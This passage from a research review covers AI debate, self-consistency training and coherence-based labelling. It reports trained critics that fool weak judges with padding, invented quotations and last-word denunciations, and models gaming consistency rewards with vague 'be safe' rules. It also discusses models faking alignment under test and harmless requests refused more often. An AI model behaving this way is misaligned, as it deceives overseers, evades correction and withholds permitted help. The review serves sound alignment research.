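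Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The baseline hacked this judge faster. Debate with one critique resisted hacking better, and adding a rebuttal by the generator helped further. With the rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as with the stronger judge and a critique alone. However, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the generator replied in capitals and bold type.

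In another test, the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak, because giving correct answers earned more reward than following the instruction. This is a mild test of misalignment, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, since a bad instruction is easier to override than a bad goal learned in training.

### When the critic learns to fool the judge

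The debate runs succeeded only after the researchers restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrict it.

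Another group of researchers saw this happen in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The debaters were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, limited to 768 tokens of private reasoning, and the problems came from the harder levels of the MATH benchmark. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge, the accuracy of the proposed solutions fell between that from training on the judge's opinion alone and that from training on known answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. When it had two turns, it would first agree that the solution looked correct and then denounce it in its final speech, when the generator could no longer reply, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

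The generator could keep improving as the judge became less accurate because its training compared eight attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones, and later only 20% and 5%. If two thirds of the solutions are correct, the share of right verdicts falls from 80% to 45%. The judge is still more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one, so training still favors correct solutions. These results come from a single training run per setting, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline's, so the comparison between methods is weak. The critic's behavior is better established, since it also appeared with a stronger judge, though later.

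Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own result partly to task difficulty. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, so its private reasoning had to be cut short to leave room for improvement. Their runs without a word limit suggest that the contrast also arose because the critic in the Qwen experiment had more freedom to overwhelm the judge.

### When a critic improves a judge's verdicts

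*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) studied the judge without training any models. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution and there is no critic. It scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

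Debate helped in three of five pairings. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
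| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the judge's acceptance of incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 points and left its rejection of correct ones about the same. This is the more useful improvement for training, because the model is rewarded for any wrong solution the judge accepts.

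According to Elasky and colleagues, debate succeeds only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. The judges in the last two rows tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. All the debating models were better at judging solutions than at producing them, but that gap alone didn't predict where debate would help. Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions as a rule, and both conditions failed in the same pairings, so their effects are hard to separate. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a June update that added mathematics problems, the same researchers put the condition differently, saying that debate helps once the judge itself is above a certain level of capability.

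### People as judges, and panels of judges

People may use a debate differently than a weak model does. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over 100 pairs of statements about science and technology. One pair concerned whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded early research. The researchers assigned the sides and recorded each judge's opinion before and after the debate.

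Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its score would also have risen if the debate had only made people guess again. With around 90 judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The rise is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate leads people to the truth is weaker than the size of the rise suggests.

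Among models given no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models had less to learn than the people, since many of the facts were probably in their training data. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start from a true or false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4's hardly changed. The paper's title is too sweeping, because some models did correct themselves.

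Carro and colleagues also tested panels of human judges. When the judges worked separately and the researchers combined their verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy beyond what the debate had achieved. More confident verdicts were generally more accurate. Keeping only those held with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but left only 28% of the verdicts.

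Panels of models gained less. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 started with a mix of true and false beliefs, a vote scored 53.8%, and a discussion that had to end in consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Seven copies did no better than three. In these panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (25.8%) than they corrected a wrong one (17.7%). Panels of different models reversed that pattern, and discussion among seven models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas in their prompts, so the benefit may not come from the models alone.

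People have weaknesses that a trained debater could exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30% of the judges identified the side using a trick, and those judges were less likely to vote for it. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average effect of these tricks may be smaller. The study also does not show that debaters would learn the tricks in training.

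Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the gap may be partly because some stories were easier.

### Better verdicts and better answers

These results mostly measure different things. Elasky, Carro and their colleagues tested whether a debate improves a judge's verdict when no model is being trained, while Kenton and colleagues tested whether a model gives better answers after being trained on thousands of verdicts. A critic might add little at the start of training, when the judge can assess answers well enough alone, and become valuable later, once the generator has learned to deceive an unaided judge. Or a critic that helps before training may learn to mislead.

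Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's opening statement provided all of the benefit and that later speeches, including rebuttals, changed almost nothing. In the training runs with the weakened judge, however, a rebuttal did help, perhaps because the critic had by then learned to make false accusations that needed an answer. With the stronger judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage in training either.

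Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and they conclude that training both players is essential. They also cite an experiment in which critiques improved accuracy but optimizing the critic added little. That experiment used different tasks and models, and it imitated training by selecting the best of several outputs, which can't teach a model to produce new ones as training can. If a fixed critic were enough, developers could avoid the risk of training one to deceive.

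A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge limits what debate can achieve. They froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time with known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions quite well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. Either the judge was hard to convince, or it was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

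The main experiment used no known answers in training, so it relied on the judge's own ability to tell good mathematics from bad. That judge could solve two thirds of the problems unaided. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder to detect on questions of value or open-ended research, where a judge cannot check an argument by working out the answer.

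## Training what a model says about itself to match what it does

Anyone can check a model's claims about its own conduct by watching what it does, whereas a judge may be unable to check an argument about values. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models for their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request and then sent them thousands of such requests. Llama-3.3-70B claimed to refuse 36 of the 45 kinds without exception, but on average only about 25% of its responses fitted its stated policies. The figure was 55% for GPT-4.1 and 80% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which gave no testable policy for 13 of the kinds. A keyword check counted long responses without a refusal phrase as compliance, so it may have missed some refusals.

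*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains a model so that what it says about itself matches what it does. In one example, the small Llama-3.1-8B said it would not produce discriminatory content, then agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. Training could remove the contradiction by making the model either refuse such requests or say that it complies with them.

### One score for two separate answers

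Self-CTRL uses the consistency function $\phi$ to compare a model's answers to two kinds of prompt. The first is a question $x_m$ about how the model handles a class of requests, which the model answers with an explanation $m$. The second is a request $x$ from that class, which the model answers with a response $y$. The model writes each answer without seeing the other. The score $\phi(m,y)$ is high if the explanation fits the response, and the goal of training is to raise its expected value.

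By this standard, an explanation is good if it lets an outsider predict what the model will do. A model that refused every prompt containing the word "bomb", and no others, would have a poor policy, but stating that policy would be an excellent explanation.

The score can change the explanation, the response or both. Training moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\lambda\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(m\mid x_m)\big)\,\phi(m,y)\Big],$$

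where $\lambda$ now sets the mix between the two. With $\lambda=0$, called explanation training, only the explanation term counts, and the model learns to describe what it already does. With $\lambda=1$, called behaviour training, it learns to do what it already claims. The same weights produce both outputs, so training one can disturb the other. Runs that train one side therefore add a KL penalty to limit drift on the other.

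The method samples a group of explanations, eight in the refusal experiment, and normally scores each one against a fixed reference, the model's most probable response to the request. It then trains on the scores as GRPO does. It scores responses the same way, with the most probable explanation as the reference.

Pres and colleagues describe this as multi-agent reinforcement learning with "centralized training and decentralized execution". The explainer and the responder each receive only their own prompt, while the training procedure computes a shared reward from both outputs. Like the consensus game, this game has useless equilibria. For example, a model gets a perfect score if it describes itself as refusing every request and then does refuse every request.

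### A hundred coins

The first experiment uses explanations that a formula can score. Pres and colleagues named 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to produce sequences of flips for each. For 50 of the coins, the model also learned to state the probability as a short Python function. Explanation training then used 40 of the 50 coins on which the model had been trained only on flips, and held out the other 10 for testing.

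The score is the average log-probability of the model's own flips under the bias it states, so it doesn't depend on the true bias. If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, a stated bias of 0.7 scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76.

Pres and colleagues measured the result with $R^2$, which is 1 if every stated bias is exactly right and 0 if the statements are no more accurate than stating the average bias for every coin. On the 40 training coins, $R^2$ against the model's own flips rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On the 10 held-out coins, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model trained directly on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. Against the true biases of the held-out coins, Self-CTRL scored 0.63 and the comparison model scored 0.69. These small differences mean little with only ten coins, but Self-CTRL came close to direct supervision without using the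 true biases of its 40 training coins.

Training the model's stated probabilities to match its flips also made them more accurate, because the initial fine-tuning had already taught the model to produce roughly the right proportion of heads. A penalty kept the flips from drifting while the statements changed. Without it, training the flips as well could have destroyed that accuracy, since a model that always produces heads and states a probability of 1 scores 0, the highest possible value, whatever the coin's real bias.

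### The model as its own jury

No formula can decide whether a response follows a rule written in ordinary language, so for the refusal experiment Pres and colleagues had the model judge its own responses. They took user requests from SpecEval, a dataset that tests whether models follow behavioural principles, and sorted them into ten categories such as privacy and hate speech. The model described in two or three sentences what it would not write for a given category, what it would write, and under what conditions.

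Eight jurors, all the same model under different instructions, then judged whether a response complied with the stated rule. Four each favored one moral theory (utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics or care ethics), and the other four each rejected one. The score was the average probability the jurors gave to "yes". The jurors should give similar verdicts on a precise rule but split over a promise to be good and respectful, because they disagree about what is good.

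Pres and colleagues first wanted each juror to estimate how probable the response was under the rule, which would have measured prediction directly. The estimates varied too little to train on, and it was hard to make jurors apply the rule instead of judging whether the response was good. Asking whether the response complied with the rule worked better, but a response can comply with a rule that doesn't predict it. For example, a rule against giving bomb instructions is compatible with both answering and refusing a question about tax, so it predicts neither. Pres and colleagues consider this the biggest limitation of the experiment.

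Models often exploited this training by stating the same principle, "be safe", for every category. Such a rule is hard to break because the model can interpret it to fit almost anything it does. Broad categories that don't overlap, a demand for concrete criteria and the divided jury made this exploit harder. To prevent blanket refusal, behaviour training also included ordinary instruction data and a reward for engaging with requests that the stated rule did not forbid.

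These measures were not enough for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly every request in the data. The jurors almost all agreed from the start, since there were hardly any refusals to explain. Vague and specific rules scored equally well, and explanation training did little to help an outsider predict the model's refusals. Pres and colleagues conclude that the data must contain requests on both sides of the distinction a rule is supposed to make.

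### What the auditor could predict

The main test of the explanations used an outside auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one version, the auditor predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the model's rule. The gain from the rule is the share of the auditor's errors that it removes:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with rule}-\text{accuracy without rule}}{1-\text{accuracy without rule}}.$$

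In the other version, the auditor read the rule and wrote new requests that the model should refuse or accept if the rule was accurate. The table gives the share of "should refuse" requests that the model refused. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and a failure means the model complied with one.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Auditor's accuracy without rule (%) | Gain from rule | "Should refuse" requests refused (%) | HarmBench failures (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
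|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | −0.09 | 36 | 15.0 | 1 or 3 (the paper gives both) |
| Explanation | 73.2 | 0.81 | 92 | not stated | 3 |
| Mixed ($\lambda=0.5$) | not stated | 0.66 | 91 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Behaviour | 78.5 | −0.29 | 62 | 0.5 | 10 |

The two main results, the rise from 36% to 92% and the fall from 15.0% to 0.5%, come from different models. Explanation training made the rules informative. The gain of 0.81 implies that seeing the rule raised the auditor's accuracy from about 73% to 95%. Behaviour training made the model safer, but reading its rules then made the auditor slightly less accurate. The untrained rules were vague, so training the model to obey them made it more cautious in general, which the auditor could predict without reading any rule.

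A model that refuses one harmless request in ten would annoy many users. The rate before training was 3% at most, yet Pres and colleagues describe the increase as small. Mixed training looks like the better compromise, since it kept most of both benefits. MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, stayed within about two points of the original 62% under every version.

It is less clear how much of the safety gain comes from consistency. A baseline that rewarded responses the model would endorse, without showing it any stated rule, did slightly better than behaviour training on the auditor's new requests. Pres and colleagues suggest that the model may already have some usable knowledge of its own principles, and that a written rule can be narrower than that knowledge.

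### Agreement on a worse rule

The score doesn't measure whether a rule is good. In one example, a user asks for a company policy that gives an AI assistant "ultimate control" over which projects to pursue. The untrained model broke its own stated rule by writing the policy, and the jury gave it a score of 0. After explanation training, the model still wrote the policy, but its rule for requests about AI and human control now prohibited only things like credit card hacking and descriptions of suicide methods. The jury gave this rule and response a perfect score.

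The jurors were instructed to answer "no" if a rule was irrelevant to the request, but they evidently did not apply that test. In another example, the model offered to screen university applicants for "cultural fit" with attention to minority candidates. Explanation training again did not change the model's behavior and reduced the rule to a short list of extreme harms.

The 92% may partly reflect easier test requests. The auditor wrote these requests from each model's own rule, so the trained and untrained models faced different ones, and a rule that names only extreme harms leads to requests that almost any model would refuse. For example, after explanation training, one of the auditor's "should refuse" requests asked how to engineer a deadly virus. The better predictions on the fixed set of 400 borderline requests are stronger evidence, because narrower rules alone would not make those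 requests easier.

A narrow rule can still be useful to an overseer. If a model's honest account of its policy on AI control mentions only credit card fraud, a developer has reason to investigate. But someone could mistake a high consistency score for evidence of good conduct.

Behaviour training carries the opposite risk. It takes the stated rule as the standard, so if a model sincerely stated a harmful principle, the same reward would train it to follow that principle more reliably. Africa and Mani saw a related problem when consistency training made sycophantic models worse. Behaviour training made Llama safer because Llama's description of itself was better than its conduct, which may be common among models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how often they would do various harmful things, and how often a capable AI agent in general would. The estimates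 were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself. This flattering bias makes self-reports less reliable, but it gives behaviour training a higher standard.

### Whether the model is describing itself

A model could also earn the reward by learning how AI assistants usually behave, without learning anything about itself. Blandfort and Pawar tested this possibility on 12 models that had not had such training. They measured how often each model showed behaviors such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, across many situations, and asked it to predict these rates. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but with the same information, asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves gave 0.28. Averaging other models' answers about themselves gave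 0.35. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own tendencies.

Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour, but the improvement need not come from self-knowledge. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models from three families to answer questions about their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. All three improved, but in one test a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama did.

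The coin experiment is harder to explain this way, because general knowledge of AI assistants cannot reveal the bias of an invented coin. The refusal experiment leaves the question open, because Pres and colleagues show that the auditor did better with the trained model's rules than without them, but did not test whether another model's rules would have worked as well. The difference may not matter to an overseer who only wants accurate predictions, but it does if the overseer hopes to learn about a fault that other models don't share.

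Another difficulty is that training a model to describe itself can change the behaviour it describes. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models' behaviour shifted, so their new descriptions partly fitted their old behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this need not happen. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint about the right option, were missing. The training explanations all described the original model, and a KL penalty kept the trained model's behaviour close to the original's.

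The behaviour still drifted a little, and the explanations changed with it. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The researchers also tested mixing in training on warm, empathetic conversations, which tends to increase sycophancy. The explanations reflected that change too, although no training example had described it.

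Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible reason for the difference. A model computes how to respond to a single prompt while reading it, so training can connect that computation to a report. How often the model does something across many situations is not computed in any one place. The model computes a coin's bias when it reads the prompt, because it needs the bias to produce the next flip. A policy on privacy requests is closer to a pattern across many situations, and may be harder to learn to report.

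### The self-model objection

In *Position*, the earlier paper that proposed the $\phi$ objective, Pres and colleagues raise a deeper worry, that their own programme could help a model recognise when developers are training or testing it. A model could satisfy a few consistency requirements by learning each one separately, but as the requirements multiply across situations and over time, it becomes more efficient to store one stable picture of what the model is, what it tends to do and how people treat it. With that picture, the model could recognise its situation and apply what it has read about how developers train and test models.

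That ability could support longer plans and more strategic behaviour. Pres and colleagues do not consider this harmful in itself, but they worry about a model that becomes consistent by following a coherent but unsafe policy, such as appearing aligned under scrutiny. A self-model would help it anticipate oversight and pursue its own aims more effectively.

Pres and colleagues reply that a model which describes itself faithfully should be easier to oversee. Auditors now have to search for deception with large numbers of adversarial prompts, whereas a faithful model might report that it intends to deceive. They note that researchers have already recorded at least one model reporting its own misalignment. They also argue that deception is harder to sustain when a model's explanations and actions have to agree across many situations.

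Guo and colleagues' results support part of this reply, since they show that explanations can reveal changes that nobody trained the model to report. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that current models have little of the risky self-model described in the objection. That is only limited reassurance, because the training aims to improve models' knowledge of themselves. Models also need that knowledge to report their intentions, so it would be hard to get the benefit without some of the risk.

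The reply is weakest for a model that is already deceptive. Self-CTRL rewards agreement between a model's explanations and its behaviour in training. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and describes itself as well behaved, gets the full reward without disclosing what it would do elsewhere. Training can also miss rare behaviour in a model that isn't deceptive. In the refusal experiment, explanation training compares each rule with the model's most probable response, so a harmful response that the model gives one time in ten would normally not count against the rule. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that Self-CTRL may miss rare behaviours, and they did not test it on deliberately adversarial requests.

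Zeng and colleagues warn that accurate self-reports can also help attackers, because a report that explains to an auditor why a model refused a harmful request can show an attacker how to reword the request so that the model accepts it. In their preliminary tests, such reports gave attackers a small benefit that depended on the setting.

Pres and colleagues therefore consider it essential to test any model trained for consistency separately for deception, situational awareness and unintended goals, rather than rely only on what the model says about itself.

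## Coherence in place of human labels, and its effect on alignment

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for the labels that fit together best across a whole dataset, whereas Self-CTRL compares one explanation with one response. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* for tasks that people can't judge reliably. They argue that a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness, so training only needs to bring them out.

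A set of labels is coherent here if the model can predict each label from the others, which is a looser meaning than in the trader games. ICM has no separate generator or validator, but it resembles a common-interest game in which each example is a player, its label is its strategy, and all players share one score.

### Labels that predict one another

The examples are claims to mark as true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". Let $D$ be the set of examples $x_i$ with their current labels $y_i$. Its score is

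$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)-I(D).$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example, the model computes the probability of that example's label given all the other examples and their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions between pairs of labels, and $\alpha$, usually 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

Under the logical rules, two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be right, and A can't be better than B while B is better than A. Without these rules, calling every claim true would make each label easy to predict, much as constant answers protected collapsed models from the trader.

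Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on the tests that check a program is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

The table adds invented probabilities and uses natural logarithms. It counts each contradiction twice, once in each order, as the paper's formula does.

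| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Predictability × 50 | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.97 | −6.1 | 4 | −10.1 |

The top row matches what people mean by "harmless". The next row also follows a single rule, but the model finds that rule a poor fit for the word. The mixed labels follow no rule, so they predict one another badly. Calling everything true narrowly wins in this example, which shows why a penalty may not be enough. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

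1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example, preferably an unlabelled one with a logical link to a labelled one, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the best.
4. Accept the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by $d$, accept it with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search.

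Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor set of labels. The search can also revisit old labels and correct early mistakes. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. The search takes two to four steps per example, and the model then trains on the resulting labels.

### Results against human labels

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models after fine-tuning on different labels. Before training, and without examples in the prompt, the models scored between 48% and 60% on the first three tasks.

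| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

ICM came within about a point of the benchmark's own labels on three tasks. On Alpaca, it beat human labels, but each of those labels came from one person, while the test used a majority vote of four people. The blog task tested something models do better than people, since human annotators were right only 60% of the time.

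Labels that matched ICM's accuracy but had random errors worked less well. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. That would make them easier to learn from, but it would also mean that training confirms the model's misconceptions. Without the logical rules, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label, while results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse.

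The researchers then used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They started with 5,000 pairs of responses and had the pretrained model label which response in each pair was more helpful, harmless and honest. The examples were too long to fit in one prompt, so they used a variant of ICM that fine-tunes the model on some of the labelled examples and then relabels the rest with it. The final labels were used to train a reward model, which scored the assistant's responses during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

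After 250,000 training episodes each, the two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, perhaps because human labels are better where answers are clearly right or wrong. That assistant also learned up to 2.5 times as fast on chat. However, the scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, not people, so the result depends on how well that model reflects human judgment.

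Tests of the reward models were less favorable. The Claude 4 Sonnet version trained with ICM chose the better response 79% of the time on RewardBench. It beat a version trained on 512 human labels but did worse on average than one trained on 5,000. On two difficult parts of the test, most reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

### Finding the wrong concept

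ICM can find only concepts that are salient to the pretrained model, meaning ones it readily connects with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one containing the word "sun". The model had no way to know this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. The researchers therefore still want people to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

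A more dangerous failure would be to find a different salient concept. Earlier unsupervised methods often picked up any prominent feature that satisfied the logical rules, and Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as the remedy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give reason to doubt that it is enough. Instead of ICM, they tested a method that needs less compute, in which a model labels examples, reads its own labels, and relabels the examples over several rounds. Earlier work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's.

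One test paired right and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and added a character who agreed with one solution at random. Other tests added punctuation or changed the tense of one solution. Accuracy fell most when the added feature was most salient. On a set of political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when prompted about factual accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues also trained on data where 99% or all of the examples were safe, as might happen in a search for malicious code. In another test, they mixed mathematics with political opinions, on which a method should express low confidence. No method, including those that learned from labelled easy tasks, did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining methods helped only partly. ICM itself might have done somewhat better, but its score does not favor truth over other predictable features.

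*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses this flexibility to infer the values of different personas with ICM. The idea is that a persona's position on one issue limits its likely positions on related issues. If this works, a single model supports many coherent sets of labels, so coherence can't determine which values an assistant should have.

### A theory of self-improvement without feedback

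Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods can raise accuracy. They define the coherence of a list of answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ as

$$\chi=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log_2 P(a_k\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}),$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole list. ICM instead predicts each answer from all the others. The two scores favor similar answers when there are already so many examples that adding more hardly changes the predictions.

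The most coherent list of answers may not contain the best answer to each question. In the paper's example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses and gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The remaining 0.7 is split equally among four combinations: mustard or another sauce on burgers, with ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a total probability of 0.35, so each is more likely than mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, at 0.3 compared with 0.175 for mustard and ketchup.

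The example also shows that maximizing coherence can lower the average number of correct answers. If the model's probabilities are accurate, choosing mayonnaise twice gives the best chance of getting both answers correct, but each answer is correct only 30% of the time instead of 35%.

To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard technique that picks a question, draws a new answer given the current answers to all the others, and repeats. In the long run, each list of answers appears with probability proportional to $2^{\beta\chi}$, so a large $\beta$ favors the most coherent lists. The proof of this assumes that the order of the examples doesn't affect the model's probabilities, which is only roughly true of language models.

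The paper describes debate as an exact case of this process in which the two questions are why a claim is right and why it is wrong. Each side rewrites its argument after reading the other's, and the process favors pairs of arguments to which the model assigns high joint probability. This version has no judge and no reward for winning, so the result doesn't carry over to the zero-sum debate of Irving and colleagues. This version is closer to the debates in which copies of a model revise their answers. In a simpler method, the model answers questions one after another and keeps its earlier answers in the prompt. This method approximates Gibbs sampling only when $\beta$ is near 1.

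### What the theory proves

The main theorem concerns a learner that has $N$ correctly labelled samples. The learner scores possible answers by how well they fit those samples, minus a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe them, and chooses the answers with the highest score. An answer with a probability of one half takes one bit, and less probable answers take more. Qiu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the learner's accuracy. This bound is highest when the probabilities used for the penalty are as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the distribution that produces the true answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that distribution.

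The theorem covers only very unlucky samples, and the best worst-case guarantee need not give the best results in practice. The researchers point out both limits and have not compared their penalty with others. A related result in the paper gives a sense of how demanding the guarantees are. If the true answers cost $B$ bits in total, accuracy is at least about

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{4B}{N}},$$

leaving out smaller terms. With as many labelled samples as questions, this is above zero only if the true answers cost less than a quarter of a bit each. The model must therefore already give them a typical probability of more than 0.84, given the preceding answers. At a probability of 0.99, the guaranteed accuracy is about 76%.

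ICM uses no labels, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximizing coherence alone can have the same effect, because the pretrained model already reflects the data it learned from. They give a heuristic argument for this but don't prove it.

The theory also has to explain why the process wouldn't settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. The researchers argue that most falsehoods conflict with the pretraining data and so have low coherence. They accept that this argument fails if the true answers are less coherent than the model's average answers, which could happen with a misconception common in the training data.

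Their experiments are small. Gibbs sampling raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on sets of 100 GSM8K problems from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. In each run, accuracy peaked earlier, at 45.9% on average, but identifying the peak would require knowing the correct answers. In preliminary runs, the model sometimes collapsed onto a narrow range of poor answers. The researchers reduced this by generating half of the new answers without including the current ones in the prompt, which keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, much as a KL penalty does.

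Another experiment gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. After 2,048 rounds, the emotional style had spread to the scientific answers. When asked about photosynthesis, the model wrote about "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues describe the case as lightly cherry-picked, but it shows that greater coherence can make answers worse.

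They also report a more encouraging result. A very small model gave higher probabilities to GPT-5's deliberately deceptive mathematics solutions than to its honest ones, but the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much related solutions helped to predict one another. The deceptive solutions came from a prompt that asked for convincing errors, so it is unclear whether the measure would detect a model trained to deceive.

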